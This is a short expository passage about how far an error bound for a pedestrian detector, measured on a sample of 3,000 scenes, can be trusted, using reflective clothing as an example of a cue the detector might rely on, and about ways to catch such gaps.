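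This limit is reliable only for scenes like those in the sample. If every person in the 3,000 scenes wore reflective clothing, a detector that responded only to the reflections would have matched the concept "pedestrian present" each time, and the limit wouldn't apply to a person in a dark coat. It could also fail in a different town or season. She therefore still needs varied scenes, and probably a second sensor that doesn't depend on the same cues. She can also keep the simple model running in approved cars and record every scene in which its output differs from the detector's. Some of these differences will be the simple model's mistakes, but others may lead her to a cue missing from the list.
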